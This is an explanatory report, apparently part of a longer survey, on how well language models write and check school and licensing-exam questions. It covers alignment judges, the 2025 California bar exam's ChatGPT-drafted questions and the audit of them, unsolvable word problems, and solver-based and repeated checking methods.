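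The study measures this separately as answerability, but its judge was Qwen3-4B, a model half the size of the question writer. It passed 99.3 per cent of KT4EQG's questions on the application module. The study does not report the judge's result for the sequence question, and it describes the judge's task as spotting missing conditions, so the judge may not have looked for contradictions. Small models are also weak at detecting unsolvable problems. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a Qwen3-4B model flagged only 38.8 per cent of unsolvable puzzles and contest problems. At that detection rate, the 0.7 per cent of KT4EQG's questions that the judge rejected would mean that about 1.8 per cent were unsolvable. Third-grade problems should be easier to judge, but the wording of the instructions matters too. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi,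 Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) reports far more correct refusals from the same family of models once the prompt allowed "unsolvable" as an answer.

The alignment marks in the examples are not fully reliable either. For a concept about trees planted at both ends of a road, Qwen3-8B and PromptCoT-2.0 wrote nearly the same question, which asks for the distance from the first to the last of ten trees in a row with a fixed gap between them. PromptCoT-2.0 got a tick, while Qwen3-8B got only a mark for partial alignment. The gap is 5 metres in one question and 2 metres in the other, but that can't explain the different marks.

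### How often teachers find a mismatch

*MathFish* (Lucy, August and colleagues, 2024) relied on teachers instead. Three models each wrote 100 problems for US school standards, which are official descriptions of what students should learn, and sixteen teachers with experience reviewing curricula judged them. The teachers found that 52 of GPT-4's problems fully matched the standard and another 33 partly matched it. A checker that also ran on GPT-4 passed 96. For Llama-2-70b, an open model from 2023, the teachers accepted 19 and the checker passed 76. The checker ranked the models in the right order, but its pass rates were too high to be useful estimates of how many problems matched the standard.

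Newer models seem to miss the concept less often. In *EDUMATH*, Christ, Molitz and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 the full text of a standard and eight sample problems. Their percentages imply 24 mismatches among 750 problems, or about 3 per cent. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from 2025, had a mismatch rate of about 17 per cent. These counts come from an automatic checker, so given the GPT-4 result they may well be too low. But teachers' ratings are imperfect too, since two teachers rating the same problem for this project agreed on alignment only 75 per cent of the time.

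Automatic checks get harder as the wrong concept gets closer to the right one. In *Scaling Item-to-Standard Alignment with Large Language Models*, Karimi-Malekabadi, Razavi and Powers (2025) deliberately paired exam questions with wrong skills, some from another subject and some from the same topic. GPT-4o-mini missed 23 per cent of the mismatches in kindergarten mathematics. The verifier in KT4EQG's simulation has to name the concept that a question practises, rather than just answer yes or no about a given one. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) reports that a language model given this task named the right concept for 192 of 325 official example problems from New York State.

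Overall pass rates also depend on the judge. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) generated 9,074 English-language exercises, and 97.8 per cent passed a commercial AI evaluator that scores alignment among other qualities. Three judges from other companies then rescored a sample. They agreed with the first evaluator on what to accept barely more than chance would predict (about 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

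### Why models drift off the concept

None of these experiments isolates a cause, but the failed questions suggest a few.

One reason questions miss their concept may be that the concept's name gives the model too little information. The baselines in *KT4EQG* received only a label, such as "Single Unitization Problem", which means finding the value of one unit first. Qwen3-8B produced a problem about subtracting 6 from 24 apples, and ScaleQuest produced one about how many digits the number 200 has. Even KT4EQG's accepted question is debatable. If 5 monkeys eat 25 peaches in 5 minutes, how long do 10 monkeys need to eat 80? The answer is 8 minutes, but finding what one monkey eats in one minute takes two divisions. If "single" means a single division, the question belongs to a neighbouring concept. Labelled exercises show a model where such boundaries lie, which may be why they produced more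 than half of the total rise in the reward.

Models also default to familiar problems. For the concept of finding how many there are of each of two things from their combined totals, KT4EQG generated a question about 23 motorcycles and cars with 54 wheels in total. Qwen3-8B generated one about how many of 24 apples are green if 10 are red. The prompt specifies third-grade students, and subtracting apples is probably the most common kind of question for them. Across the simulation, 35 per cent of Qwen3-8B's questions tested the same concept, even though the model was given the target concept each time. For KT4EQG, the most frequent concept accounted for 5 per cent.

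A question can also use the right words without requiring the skill. For arithmetic sequences, PromptCoT-2.0 described a clock that strikes once at one o'clock, twice at two and so on, and then asked how often it strikes in 15 minutes. The strikes form an arithmetic sequence, but the question gives no starting time and never uses the pattern. Similarly, one of the teachers working with Lucy and colleagues rejected a geometry problem because it supplied the formulas for a circle's area and circumference, which students were supposed to know. An embedding-based verifier may accept such questions, since *MathNet* (2026) reports that general-purpose embedding models often match on keywords such as "triangle". KT4EQG's verifier was trained against close alternatives, which should help, but reinforcement learning still rewards any wording the verifier happens to favour.

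When a standard is detailed, the usual mistake is to cover only part of it. Of the 24 mismatches the GPT models produced in Christ and colleagues' study, 20 left out something important, three required an extra topic, and only one ignored the standard entirely. In an example from the same project, the standard was multiplication, but the problem asked students to arrange 24 boxes of 15 books in displays of 8. Students must multiply and then divide, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of the two they can't do.

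Fuller instructions seem to help. *VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used the same base model as KT4EQG, without extra training, to write questions for Vietnam's final school year. The model was given a specific learning outcome and sample questions of the right format and difficulty, and it checked and revised its own drafts. Mathematics teachers judged 95.5 per cent of 44 questions to be on target. The researchers did not test the parts of the method separately, so the checking may have helped as much as the instructions. The teachers considered only 56.8 per cent of the questions ready for use, mostly because of unclear presentation or the wrong difficulty. In the error reports for this model and a second one, "wrong learning outcome" appears twice and "invalid problem statement" 14 times.

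## The 2025 California bar exam: weak questions that passed review

The California bar exam decides who may practise law in the state. Although it is a licensing exam and not a learning system, it is relevant here because a state audit compared its AI-written questions with questions from other sources on the same test. About 4,200 people took the test in February 2025, so differences between classes or courses cannot explain the results. The fullest account is the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (July 2026).

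The exam is better known for its software crashes, which were so frequent that the authorities adjusted the scoring and the pass rate rose from about 36 to 65 per cent. The crashes were a separate problem from the quality of the questions.

### How ChatGPT came to write 29 questions

Half of the exam's score comes from 200 multiple-choice questions in seven subjects. The State Bar of California, which runs the exam, used to get them from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, a non-profit. The National Conference does not allow its questions to be used in remote exams, and the State Bar wanted a remote option, mainly to save money. In August 2024 the State Bar signed a contract with Kaplan, a test-preparation company, for new questions. That left six months to write and check them, a process that may take the National Conference up to three years.

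The State Bar also let Kaplan reuse questions written for its exam for first-year law students, which covers contracts, torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) and criminal law. But those questions covered negligence only in part and left out most of criminal procedure, including searches, confessions and the exclusion of illegally obtained evidence. The admissions office noticed this gap in October 2024, assumed Kaplan had no time to fill it, and turned to ACS Ventures, the contractor that handled the exam's statistics.

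ACS Ventures had already used AI to draft 14 questions for a trial exam in November, two in each subject. The State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, a petition from April 2025, describes the method. The contractor wrote prompts for the topics on the State Bar's list, ran them through ChatGPT (the petition gives no version) and gave the drafts a standard structure. It did not check whether the questions were legally correct or suitable for new lawyers. The 2025 exam included 29 AI-drafted questions, 11 from the trial and 18 new ones.

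The admissions staff did not tell the State Bar's executive director or its board that AI was involved. When the auditors asked who had made the decision, nobody still working there could tell them.

### How the questions performed

After the exam, ACS Ventures analysed the answers to all 200 questions and flagged 40 questions for at least one of four kinds of "performance issue". The first was low or negative discrimination, measured by the correlation between the score on a question and the total score. Twenty-three questions fell below the target of 0.10, which is more lenient than the Schreyer Institute's 0.15, and 17 of them had a negative correlation. Twelve questions had invalid options, meaning that fewer than three of the four options each attracted at least 5 per cent of candidates. Nine questions were too easy and 14 too hard, based on a target success rate of 30 to 80 per cent.

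A question with a performance issue may still be accurate, even if 96 per cent of candidates answer it correctly. Negative discrimination is more worrying because a wrong answer key can cause it. None of the four categories shows whether a question tests its intended topic.

The table compares the three sources. The figures in the last two rows come from the petition and from the State Bar of California's *Appendix of Exhibits ISO Petition on February 2025 Bar Exam Scoring*.

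| | AI-written (ACS Ventures) | Kaplan | First-year exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| With performance issues | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Removed from scoring | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| Negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| Average discrimination | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

With only 29 AI-written questions, the 45 per cent is imprecise. If they were a random sample of what this process would produce, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate would be roughly 28 to 62 per cent. The same calculation gives 11 to 24 per cent for Kaplan and 8 to 27 per cent for the first-year questions. The higher rate for AI-written questions is still unlikely to be due to chance. If someone drew 29 of the 200 questions at random, 13 or more would have performance issues only about once in a thousand draws. The auditors could not establish how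 reliable the State Bar's question records were, so the counts may be slightly off.

The removal rates are less informative. The interval for the AI-written questions runs from about 10 to 38 per cent, which includes the rates for both other sources. Removal also did not always mean that a question was bad. The State Bar dropped all 17 questions with negative discrimination, then eight more because it had planned to score only 175, then four because of doubts about their legal accuracy. One of the eight was a contracts question that 66 per cent of candidates got right, with a good discrimination of 0.23. The State Bar still scored 19 questions with performance issues, seven of them AI-written, partly because the exam needed to cover their topics.

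Negative discrimination is probably the fairest basis for comparison, and all six removed AI-written questions had it. The rate was 21 per cent for AI-written questions and 6 per cent for the other two sources together. A random draw would produce a result that bad about 2 per cent of the time.

The petition also shows how often candidates chose each option. On one AI-written criminal law question, 34 per cent chose the key and 50 per cent chose the same wrong option. The correlation between choosing the key and the total score was −0.15, and with this many candidates, chance would typically move it by only about 0.015. A wrong key, an ambiguous stem or a wrong option that attracts people who know a little more could produce these numbers. The petition does not include the wording of the questions, so the cause is unclear.

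ACS Ventures seems to have applied its own targets loosely. By the petition's figures, 20 of the 29 AI-written questions miss at least one target, rather than 13. One civil procedure question, with a success rate of 29 per cent and a discrimination of 0.09, misses two targets but was not flagged. For the other sources, the petition gives these details only for removed questions, so it is unclear how much a stricter count would also raise their rates.

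### What the reviewers missed

A panel of legal professionals reviewed every question. The panellists, 17 in all, were mostly law school staff and recently licensed lawyers, and they did not know who had written which question. They checked whether the topic label was right, whether the marked answer was correct and the other options wrong, whether the question suited a new lawyer, and whether it was free of bias. A single subject expert then edited the questions and was responsible for ensuring that each had the right answer marked and tested the right issue. The National Conference of Bar Examiners uses 14 such experts, two for each subject.

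The State Bar later removed 29 questions. The panels had raised issues with 17 of them and passed the other 12. The expert saw 25 of the 29 in his first review and approved all 25 after his edits.

The California State Auditor concludes that a question's reviews had little connection to whether it was later removed. The expert's record supports this. The panels' record is harder to judge, because the auditors do not report how often the panels objected to the 171 questions that stayed. If they also objected to 59 per cent of those, their objections did not predict which questions would be removed. An objection could also lead to a revision, so a panel may have found one fault in a removed question and missed another, or the revision may not have fixed the fault it found.

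Twelve days before the exam, the expert reviewed all 200 questions again. He found 60 that needed minor wording or grammar corrections and six that might be legally inaccurate. The State Bar had already printed the exam materials and uploaded the questions, so it made no changes. The expert had approved four of the six in his first review. The other two were among 23 questions from the November trial that the State Bar had left out of that review because it was short of time and did not want edits to invalidate the trial statistics.

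None of the six questions was AI-written; the petition's lists show that four came from Kaplan and two from the first-year exam. Candidates had complained of typos, strange wording and legal inaccuracies, and the Daily Journal's *AI-generated exam questions caused disproportionate problems, State Bar says* (2025) treats the statistics as support for their suspicion that AI was to blame. The expert's doubts about legal accuracy do not support that suspicion. The scorers apparently accepted two answers to one of the Kaplan questions, on contracts, because its recorded success rate of 62 per cent is exactly the combined share of candidates who chose A (22 per cent) and C (40 per cent).

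The expert and the statistics also found entirely different faults. None of the six legally doubtful questions had negative discrimination. One of them, on criminal law, reached 0.20, which is above the average for the whole exam. In the other direction, the expert's final review raised no legal doubts about any of the 17 questions with negative discrimination, and at least 10 of those passed without even a small correction. (One of the 17 seems to have failed because the software did not display it properly, which no reviewer could have foreseen.)

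Legal review and candidates' answers can catch different flaws, which is a stronger argument for using both than the removal figures alone. A lawyer can spot a question that misstates the law even if good candidates choose the expected answer. But a lawyer who knows the intended answer may not notice that the stem leads well-prepared candidates to a different one. Candidates' answers can reveal that if someone collects them before the question counts toward scores.

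The National Conference tries out every question on real candidates before counting it toward scores. The State Bar tried out only 49 questions, in November, and put the best 35 on the exam. The exam's other 165 questions had not been in that trial. Some questions that did well in the trial still had to be dropped from scoring. Of the 23 trial questions that had skipped the expert's first review, the State Bar later left four unscored.

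### Other explanations for the gap

The AI-written questions did worse, but they also differed from the others in who prepared them, how quickly, and on what topics.

ACS Ventures got its main request on 30 October 2024, and the State Bar finalised the exam on 10 January 2025. Kaplan was also rushed, with its last batch due on 1 December, so haste alone seems a weak explanation for a threefold gap. Haste may have harmed the AI-written questions more, though, because they started with less checking.

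Kaplan's questions came from a team of lawyers who wrote, edited and reviewed them several times before delivery. When a panel asked for changes, the question went back to Kaplan. ACS Ventures' staff were testing specialists, and they forwarded ChatGPT's drafts without checking the law. Mary Basick, an assistant dean at the law school of the University of California, Irvine, called the use of questions from non-lawyers "irresponsible and reckless" in the ABA Journal's *Some of California's troubled bar exam was drafted by nonlawyers*. The lack of lawyers she criticized is a confounder in the audit, which compares questions ChatGPT drafted without a lawyer to questions lawyers drafted and their colleagues corrected. The audit has no group of questions that lawyers wrote with ChatGPT.

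The topics differed as well. Of the 29 AI-written questions, 21 were in criminal law and torts, the subjects with the gap in coverage, and 12 of those 21 had performance issues. In the other subjects, 1 of the 8 AI-written questions (about 13 per cent) and 19 of the 135 other questions (about 14 per cent) had performance issues.

Torts seems to have been difficult for everyone, since 7 of the 21 questions from the other sources also had issues. In criminal law, 8 of the 14 AI-written questions had issues, compared with 1 of the 15 from other sources. These two sets are not directly comparable, because ACS Ventures was filling a gap in criminal procedure, which the first-year questions hardly touched. Rules on searches and confessions have many exceptions, so it may be harder to write a question about them with one defensible answer.

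The eight AI-written questions outside criminal law and torts probably all came from the November trial, since those subjects had no gap to fill. If so, they had already been selected once, which could explain their normal results just as well as easier topics could.

Selecting questions for their trial results cannot explain why the AI-written ones did worse overall, because it favoured them. Eleven of the 29 AI-written questions (38 per cent) were on the exam because they had done well in the trial, compared with 24 of Kaplan's 117 (21 per cent) and none of the first-year questions. Without this advantage, the gap might have been wider.

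ACS Ventures also had a conflict of interest, because it analysed questions it had written. Katie Moran, a law professor at the University of San Francisco, objected to this in Fortune's *California Bar admits it used AI to write questions* (2025), and the auditors agree that it created at least the appearance of a conflict. Any bias would presumably have made the AI-written questions look better, so it does not explain their poor results either.

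The weak questions most likely resulted from unchecked drafts, difficult topics and a review too rushed to make up for them. The result is weak evidence of how well a language model can write exam questions when experts guide it or the process includes more revision. Isley and colleagues, for example, found that AI-written questions in 91 college classes performed about as well as expert-written ones. ChatGPT has also improved a great deal since 2024, though the expert's review would have been just as rushed with a better model.

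The auditors write that using AI to develop questions "was not inherently problematic", and note that the California Supreme Court had recommended in October 2024 that the State Bar look into such technology. They criticize the State Bar for having no structured process for the change, putting no quality safeguards in ACS Ventures' contract and leaving its leaders uninformed. They recommend one standard review for all questions, whatever their source, with enough time to make corrections before the exam.

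The State Bar defends the questions mainly by citing their reliability, or how consistently they rank candidates. In April 2025, it announced that the scored questions had a reliability of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, above the target of 0.80, and that it had "confidence in the validity" of the questions. According to the petition, the scored AI-written questions also had an average discrimination of 0.18, close to the 0.21 for Kaplan's questions and 0.19 for the first-year questions.

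These figures support the claim that the exam as a whole still separated stronger from weaker candidates. They are less reassuring about the AI-written questions, because the average of 0.18 leaves out the six worst and falls to 0.13 when they are included. Reliability is also a poor test of a small group of questions. It was already 0.87 before the State Bar removed any, even though 17 questions favoured weaker candidates. Some bad questions do little harm in an exam with 170 others, but they matter much more in a learning system that picks the next task after one or two answers.

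The California Supreme Court accepted the scoring in May 2025 but wrote that it "remains concerned over the process used to draft those questions", according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025). It ordered the State Bar to return to the National Conference's questions for the July exam. The State Bar has since agreed to all of the auditors' recommendations. It now requires its board's approval before anyone uses AI to draft exam questions, and it plans to recruit three experts for each subject instead of one expert for all seven subjects. It may never need the new experts, because it has asked the court to adopt the National Conference's new exam from July 2028.

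## School mathematics problems that cannot be solved

"Pens cost 2 euros, notebooks cost 3 euros, and Mia spends 18 euros on them. How many pens did she buy?" A student who tries 3 pens and 4 notebooks gets 6 + 12 = 18 and will probably stop there. But 6 pens and 2 notebooks also cost 18 euros, as do 9 pens alone or 6 notebooks alone. The question has four answers (0, 3, 6 and 9 pens) because it leaves out a condition.

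If the stem is changed to include that Mia bought 7 items, the only solution is 3 pens and 4 notebooks. If the number is 10 instead, the problem has no solution, because even 10 pens would cost 20 euros.

Listing the possible purchases reveals both faults. Mia could have bought at most 6 notebooks, and the remaining money pays for a whole number of pens only if the number of notebooks is even. That leaves four possible purchases, with 9, 8, 7 and 6 items in total. A program that checks them finds four answers to the original question, one to the version with 7 items and none to the version with 10.

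Equations do the same job when the numbers are too large for a list. If p is the number of pens, n the number of notebooks and t the total number of items, then

2p + 3n = 18

p + n = t

Together these give n = 18 − 2t and p = 3t − 18. With t = 7, Mia bought 4 notebooks and 3 pens. But t = 10 gives 12 pens and −2 notebooks, so the program must also require non-negative whole numbers to reject this answer. Counting equations is also not enough to tell whether a problem can be solved. Two unknowns and one equation usually mean that information is missing, but if Mia had spent 5 euros, she could only have bought one pen and one notebook.

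### How often small models wrote unsolvable problems

*Elementary Math Word Problem Generation using Large Language Models* (Ariyarathne, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models, Llama-2, Zephyr and Mistral, on writing English word problems for US grades 1 to 6. The models received only a grade, a question type and the number of problems to write. The models did not write solutions, so the study has no data on wrong answer keys. Seven raters with a computing background reviewed 8,561 problems, and on a sample of 100 they agreed closely with two mathematics teachers.

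In one problem that the raters called unsolvable, Levi wants to paint a picture 5 feet long with a brush 8 inches long, and the question is how many more brushes he will need. They labelled problems with an impossible result, such as Amy eating 10 of her 8 candies, "unrealistic", a separate category. The problem about Mia's ten items could fit either category. Of the problems Llama-2 wrote with a simple prompt, 6.9 per cent were unsolvable and 4.6 per cent unrealistic, so between 7 and 12 per cent had at least one of the two faults, depending on the overlap.

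| Setting | Solvable problems |
|---|---|
| Zephyr, simple prompt | 94% |
| Llama-2, simple prompt | 93% |
| Llama-2, three other prompts | 83%, 91% and 93% |
| Llama-2, three settings for more varied wording | 77%, 88% and 90% |
| Llama-2 after extra training | 74% |
| The same, with five sample problems in the prompt | 82% |
| The same, with samples and a solvability checker | 84% |

Mistral is missing because its problems were too poor to include. The percentages are consistent with about 260 problems per setting, which would give each percentage a margin of error of roughly 3 to 5 points.

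The settings for varied wording change how the model picks its next word. By default, the model always picked the most likely word, which makes the problems repetitive. The alternative settings penalise repetition, and under one of them the share of solvable problems dropped to 77 per cent. Variety alone does not explain the drop, because the setting with 88 per cent solvable problems produced slightly more varied problems than the one with 77 per cent.

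Extra training reduced misaligned focus but increased the share of unsolvable questions. Ariyarathne and colleagues trained Llama-2 on about 4,000 problems labelled by grade and type. With five samples in the prompt, the trained model matched the requested question type 81 per cent of the time, up from 43 per cent for the untrained model, but the share of solvable problems fell from 93 to 82 per cent. Perhaps the untrained model kept writing simple addition stories, which are hard to get wrong, while the trained one attempted problems on fractions and areas.

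These models date from 2023, and newer ones do much better on similar material. The percentages that Christ and colleagues give imply that only 2 of 750 problems from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 failed because they could not be solved, compared with about 26 of 1,000 from Gemma 3 12B. The automatic judge that checked the problems may have missed some, but even if it detected only two in five, the rate for the GPT models would be under 1 per cent. Christ and colleagues also found unsolvable problems among 1,027 written by people. They removed two for this reason and rewrote several others when cleaning up the set.

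### A checker that missed most of the faults

The solvability checker in the table was a free version of Google's Gemini, prompted to try to solve each problem, ignore spelling and grammar, and report whether a solution was possible. The system discarded the problems the checker rejected and requested replacements, for up to two rounds.

In a test on 200 problems, the checker passed 88 per cent of the solvable ones and rejected 40 per cent of the unsolvable ones. These figures fit a sample of roughly 170 solvable and 30 unsolvable problems. If so, the checker rejected 20 solvable problems and 12 unsolvable ones, and passed 18 unsolvable ones. About 89 per cent of the problems it passed were solvable, only slightly more than the 85 per cent in the whole sample.

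Ariyarathne and colleagues accept the checker's approvals "despite the slight margin of error". That seems too generous for a checker that missed three in five unsolvable problems. The improvement in the table, from 82 to 84 per cent, is also so small that it could be due to chance.

Language models were no more successful as general judges of quality. In a comparison with human raters on 312 problems, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot were good at spotting unsafe topics and incomplete sentences, but their judgments of solvability correlated only weakly with the raters'.

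### Impossible questions as one of four errors

Wang and Katsaggelos, whose framework dates from January 2026, treat an impossible question as one of four kinds of hallucination, their term for fluent but wrong output. They combine the four in a score:

H = w₁H₁ + w₂H₂ + w₃H₃ + w₄H₄

Each H on the right is 1 if its error is present and 0 if not, and the weights add up to 1. H₁ covers explanations that do not support the marked answer, H₃ covers factual claims missing from a reference collection, and H₄ covers mistakes in calculation or logic. H₂ covers impossible questions and equals 1 unless there is exactly one valid answer. Mia's original question, with four answers, and the ten-item version, with none, therefore both have H₂ = 1. With equal weights, each would score 0.25 if it had no other errors.

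The definition is less clear for multiple-choice questions, because it does not specify whether to count all valid answers or only those among the options. Suppose Mia's original question comes with the options 2, 3, 4 and 5. Only 3 is valid, so the question would pass if only the options counted. A student who tests each option will find 3, but one who works out the answer and gets 6 pens will find no matching option. Counting all valid answers would reveal the missing condition.

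In the checking procedure, a generator writes the question, four options, the answer and an explanation. A detector looks for one kind of error and sends feedback, the generator revises, and the detector chooses which kind to check next. The cycle stops when the score is close to zero or another round brings almost no improvement.

The second stopping rule can end the cycle while a question is still impossible. H₂ can only be 0 or 1, so a failed attempt to repair the question leaves H₂ unchanged, and the cycle stops if nothing else in the question changes. The system would need a further rule to discard these questions.

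Wang and Katsaggelos ran the procedure with GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model from 2025, on science and mathematics questions in the style of Advanced Placement exams, which American school students take for college credit. Errors fell by about half after one round and by more than 90 per cent after seven. Wang and Katsaggelos do not report how many questions they tested, how many were impossible, or whether a person checked the detector's results. Without a human check, the fall may partly reflect the limits of what the detector can detect. If 10 of 100 questions are impossible and the detector can detect only 4, it will find none after those 4 have been repaired, even though 6 remain.

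### Why good solvers miss impossible problems

A problem can be solved by finding one route to an answer. Showing that it has exactly one answer also requires looking for a second and checking the answer against every condition, including those the solution did not need. In KT4EQG's arithmetic sequence with two different steps, anyone who works only from the two given terms gets 33 and does not notice that the steps conflict.

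Models also get little practice with unsolvable problems. Peng and colleagues point out that most existing tests contain only solvable ones. A model that has always found an answer may fill a gap in an unsolvable problem with a plausible assumption.

Ouyang (2025) measured this in *TREECUT* with chains of prices. In one example, a burger costs 14 dollars, three scrambled eggs cost 4 dollars less than two burgers, and a sandwich costs 13 dollars less than three eggs. An egg therefore costs 8 dollars and the sandwich 11. Without the sentence that links eggs to burgers, nobody can work out the sandwich's price. Ouyang's program can make any number of these pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems and vary the number of steps. In the prompt, Ouyang told the models to answer "unknown" if the conditions were insufficient. Each percentage in the table comes from 100 problems.

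| Steps | GPT-4o: solved | GPT-4o: gap recognised | o3-mini: solved | o3-mini: gap recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 86% | 100% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 81% | 100% | 77% |
| 6 | 85% | 55% | 100% | 82% |
| 8 | 84% | 39% | 100% | 77% |

On long chains, GPT-4o, from 2024, became somewhat less accurate and much worse at detecting a missing link. It made up an answer most often when the missing link was near the middle of the chain. OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, solved every answerable problem. Among the unanswerable ones, it did worst on the shortest.

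Ouyang read 20 of o3-mini's invented answers to these short problems and found the same mistake in all of them. In one problem, a pizza and 3 lasagnas cost 48 dollars at one restaurant. At another, a lasagna costs 6 dollars and a pizza works out to 15. The question asks for the price of a lasagna at the first restaurant. The model assumed that a pizza costs the same in both places and got 11 dollars. This answer contradicts its own assumption, because a lasagna would then cost 11 dollars at one restaurant and 6 at the other.

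Both models are now old. In August 2026, Zoumpoulidi and colleagues tested newer open models, including Gemma 4 31B, on 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions in English, French and Greek. The problems range from high-school to Olympiad level, much harder than Mia's. Under an ordinary prompt, the two Qwen3 models declined to answer about a quarter of the unsolvable problems, and the other models declined fewer. Allowing "unsolvable" as an answer sharply raised the share for every model.

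The researchers also looked for signs of the fault inside the models by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activations whether a problem was solvable. They then compared the probe's prediction with the model's written verdict. For Gemma 4 on unsolvable problems in English, the two agreed 27 per cent of the time under the ordinary prompt and 76 per cent when the prompt allowed the answer "unsolvable". Agreement was probably lower under the ordinary prompt because the model often wrote a solution even when its activations contained a sign of the fault.

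The probe was trained on the true labels, so it shows that the activations carry information about solvability but doesn't show that the model had reached a conclusion about it. The probe may also have detected odd wording left over from editing the problems. Still, the effect of the prompt does not depend on the probe.

Language made less difference than the prompt. Gemma 4 solved 61 per cent of the solvable problems in English, 56 per cent in French and 57 per cent in Greek. When "unsolvable" was an allowed answer, Gemma and the Qwen models identified unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but they rejected more solvable ones in French and Greek than in English. It makes sense to allow "unsolvable" in question generators despite some false alarms, because a generator that wrongly rejects a draft only has to write another, whereas a tutor that wrongly refuses to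 answer leaves a student without help.

### Solvers, judges and repeated solving

A solver is a program that works on equations instead of words. *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (2026) describes a system in which a model first writes the problem in the notation of SymPy, a free algebra program. The solver then confirms that the problem has a solution and supplies the answer for the key. A model turns the equations into a story only after this check. Given the whole-number condition, a solver would reject both of Mia's faulty questions every time.

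The risk arises when the model turns equations into words. If it omits the 7 items from the story, the question can't be solved, even though the equations are sound. When a problem starts as text, a model has to extract the equations first, and it may add missing information without indicating it, as o3-mini did with the pizza.

A language-model judge reads the text that students will see, so it can detect a forgotten condition. It can also handle problems that are hard to put into equations. But it may miss faults, as Gemini's 40 per cent shows. When Peng and colleagues planted contradictions in competition problems, they first asked the model DeepSeek-R1 to find each one unaided. If it failed, they showed it the planned contradiction and asked again. That works for building a test, but nobody can give a judge such a hint about an accidental fault.

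Nguyen and colleagues tried to make a judge more reliable by having it check each question repeatedly. Their system, VeriMath, accepts a question only after three approvals in a row. A rejection resets the count and sends the question back for repair. In one trace, the task was to find where a curve has slope −3, which happens at both x = 4 and x = −4, but the answer gave only −4. The judge identified the second solution, the writer added the condition x < 0, and the question then passed three times.

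If the judge's verdicts were fully independent, requiring three approvals in a row would, at Gemini's approval rates, let through 22 per cent of unsolvable problems instead of 60, and 69 per cent of solvable ones instead of 88. But three checks are no better than one if the judge overlooks the same gap every time. VeriMath's judge is the same model as its writer, with a different prompt.

One of its accepted questions asks for the equation of a plane. Option A is 5x − 2y − 3z = 0 and option C is −5x + 2y + 3z = 0. Multiplying either by −1 gives the other, so both describe the same plane and both are correct. The stem is sound and A is the marked answer, but the question should have only one correct option. The model gpt-oss-20b had approved it three times. Two human reviewers also rated it mathematically correct, though they failed it for unclear presentation. An algebra program could have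 compared the options immediately. Nguyen and colleagues recommend symbolic checks for unique answers and judges from other model families.

Repeated checking also takes time. VeriMath needed an average of 2.3 minutes per question with Qwen3-8B and 7.8 minutes with gpt-oss-20b. That is acceptable for filling a question bank but too slow for a student waiting for the next exercise.

In repeated independent solving, the checker receives the question without its answer and solves it several times, ideally with different models. Differing answers suggest that the question has more than one answer, and agreement on an answer other than the key suggests that the key is wrong. Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Question Answering*, show why this can work even with a single model. They asked GPT-4 for a question whose answer is 488, and it wrote "What is the sum of the first eight prime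 numbers?" When asked that question separately, it correctly answered 77. Models from that period often solved their own faulty number questions correctly, so comparing the model's solution with the intended answer exposes the error.

This check is less reliable for unsolvable questions, because several solvers can agree on the same wrong assumption. In a problem from Zoumpoulidi and colleagues' test, a town has 1,000 residents, of whom 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a garden spade. But the problem then refers to "each of the 900 residents" as also owning a bag of sweets. Given that 437 people own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three, solvers must find how many own all four.

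A solver who assumes that the town has 900 people gets 73. A solver who assumes that it has 1,000 people, all with sweets, also gets 73, because the extra 100 people have only sweets. But if only 900 of the 1,000 people have sweets, the answer depends on how many of the other 100 have nothing, and it can be as low as 40. The first two solvers resolve the problem's contradiction in opposite ways, but comparing their answers would not reveal it because the answers match.

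Solvers should therefore be allowed to reply that a question has no single answer. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes a system that combines this option with an answer check. The system builds each problem by hiding a known number and asking for it. A model then returns an answer, reports that there is no unique answer, or reports that the text reveals the hidden number. A program compares any answer with the hidden number. Mia's original question, which has four answers, would fail if the model reported no unique answer or returned 6, but it would pass if the model happened to return 3.

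None of these studies compares the three checks on the same questions. For school mathematics, the safest combination is probably to start from equations, use a solver to count the answers, and then have a different model solve the finished text with "no single answer" as a possible reply. The solver checks the mathematics, and the second model may catch a condition that was left out of the story. Most other subjects have no equations to start from, so their automatic checks are limited to language models.

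## Generate, judge and revise: a field study in 91 college classes

The contractor that used ChatGPT to draft bar exam questions in California did not check the law in them. Isley and colleagues, by contrast, have a language model judge each question as soon as it is written, and they add the verdict to the prompt for the next question. They tested the resulting exams on college students in spring 2025, in one of the largest field studies of AI-written questions.

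### From course materials to ten questions

Instructors supplied a course description, a syllabus and old homework or exams. The researchers converted these to plain text and put them in the prompt, along with five questions from a 2012 practice exam for Advanced Placement (AP) Statistics as examples of good work. Every class got the same five, so even a biochemistry exam started from statistics examples. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, did both the writing and the judging:

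1. The model writes one question with four options, a key and an explanation. The prompt asks for several steps of reasoning, distractors that reflect misconceptions, and a level at which the average student would score about 50 per cent.
2. A second prompt gives the model the course materials, the stem and the options, and asks for "Keep" or "Remove". Grounds for removal include a concept that the materials don't cover, simple formula-plugging, course logistics, and overlap with earlier questions.
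3. The question joins the writer's prompt as a good or bad example. The prompt holds the first five of each kind.
4. The cycle repeats until the judge has kept 20 questions.
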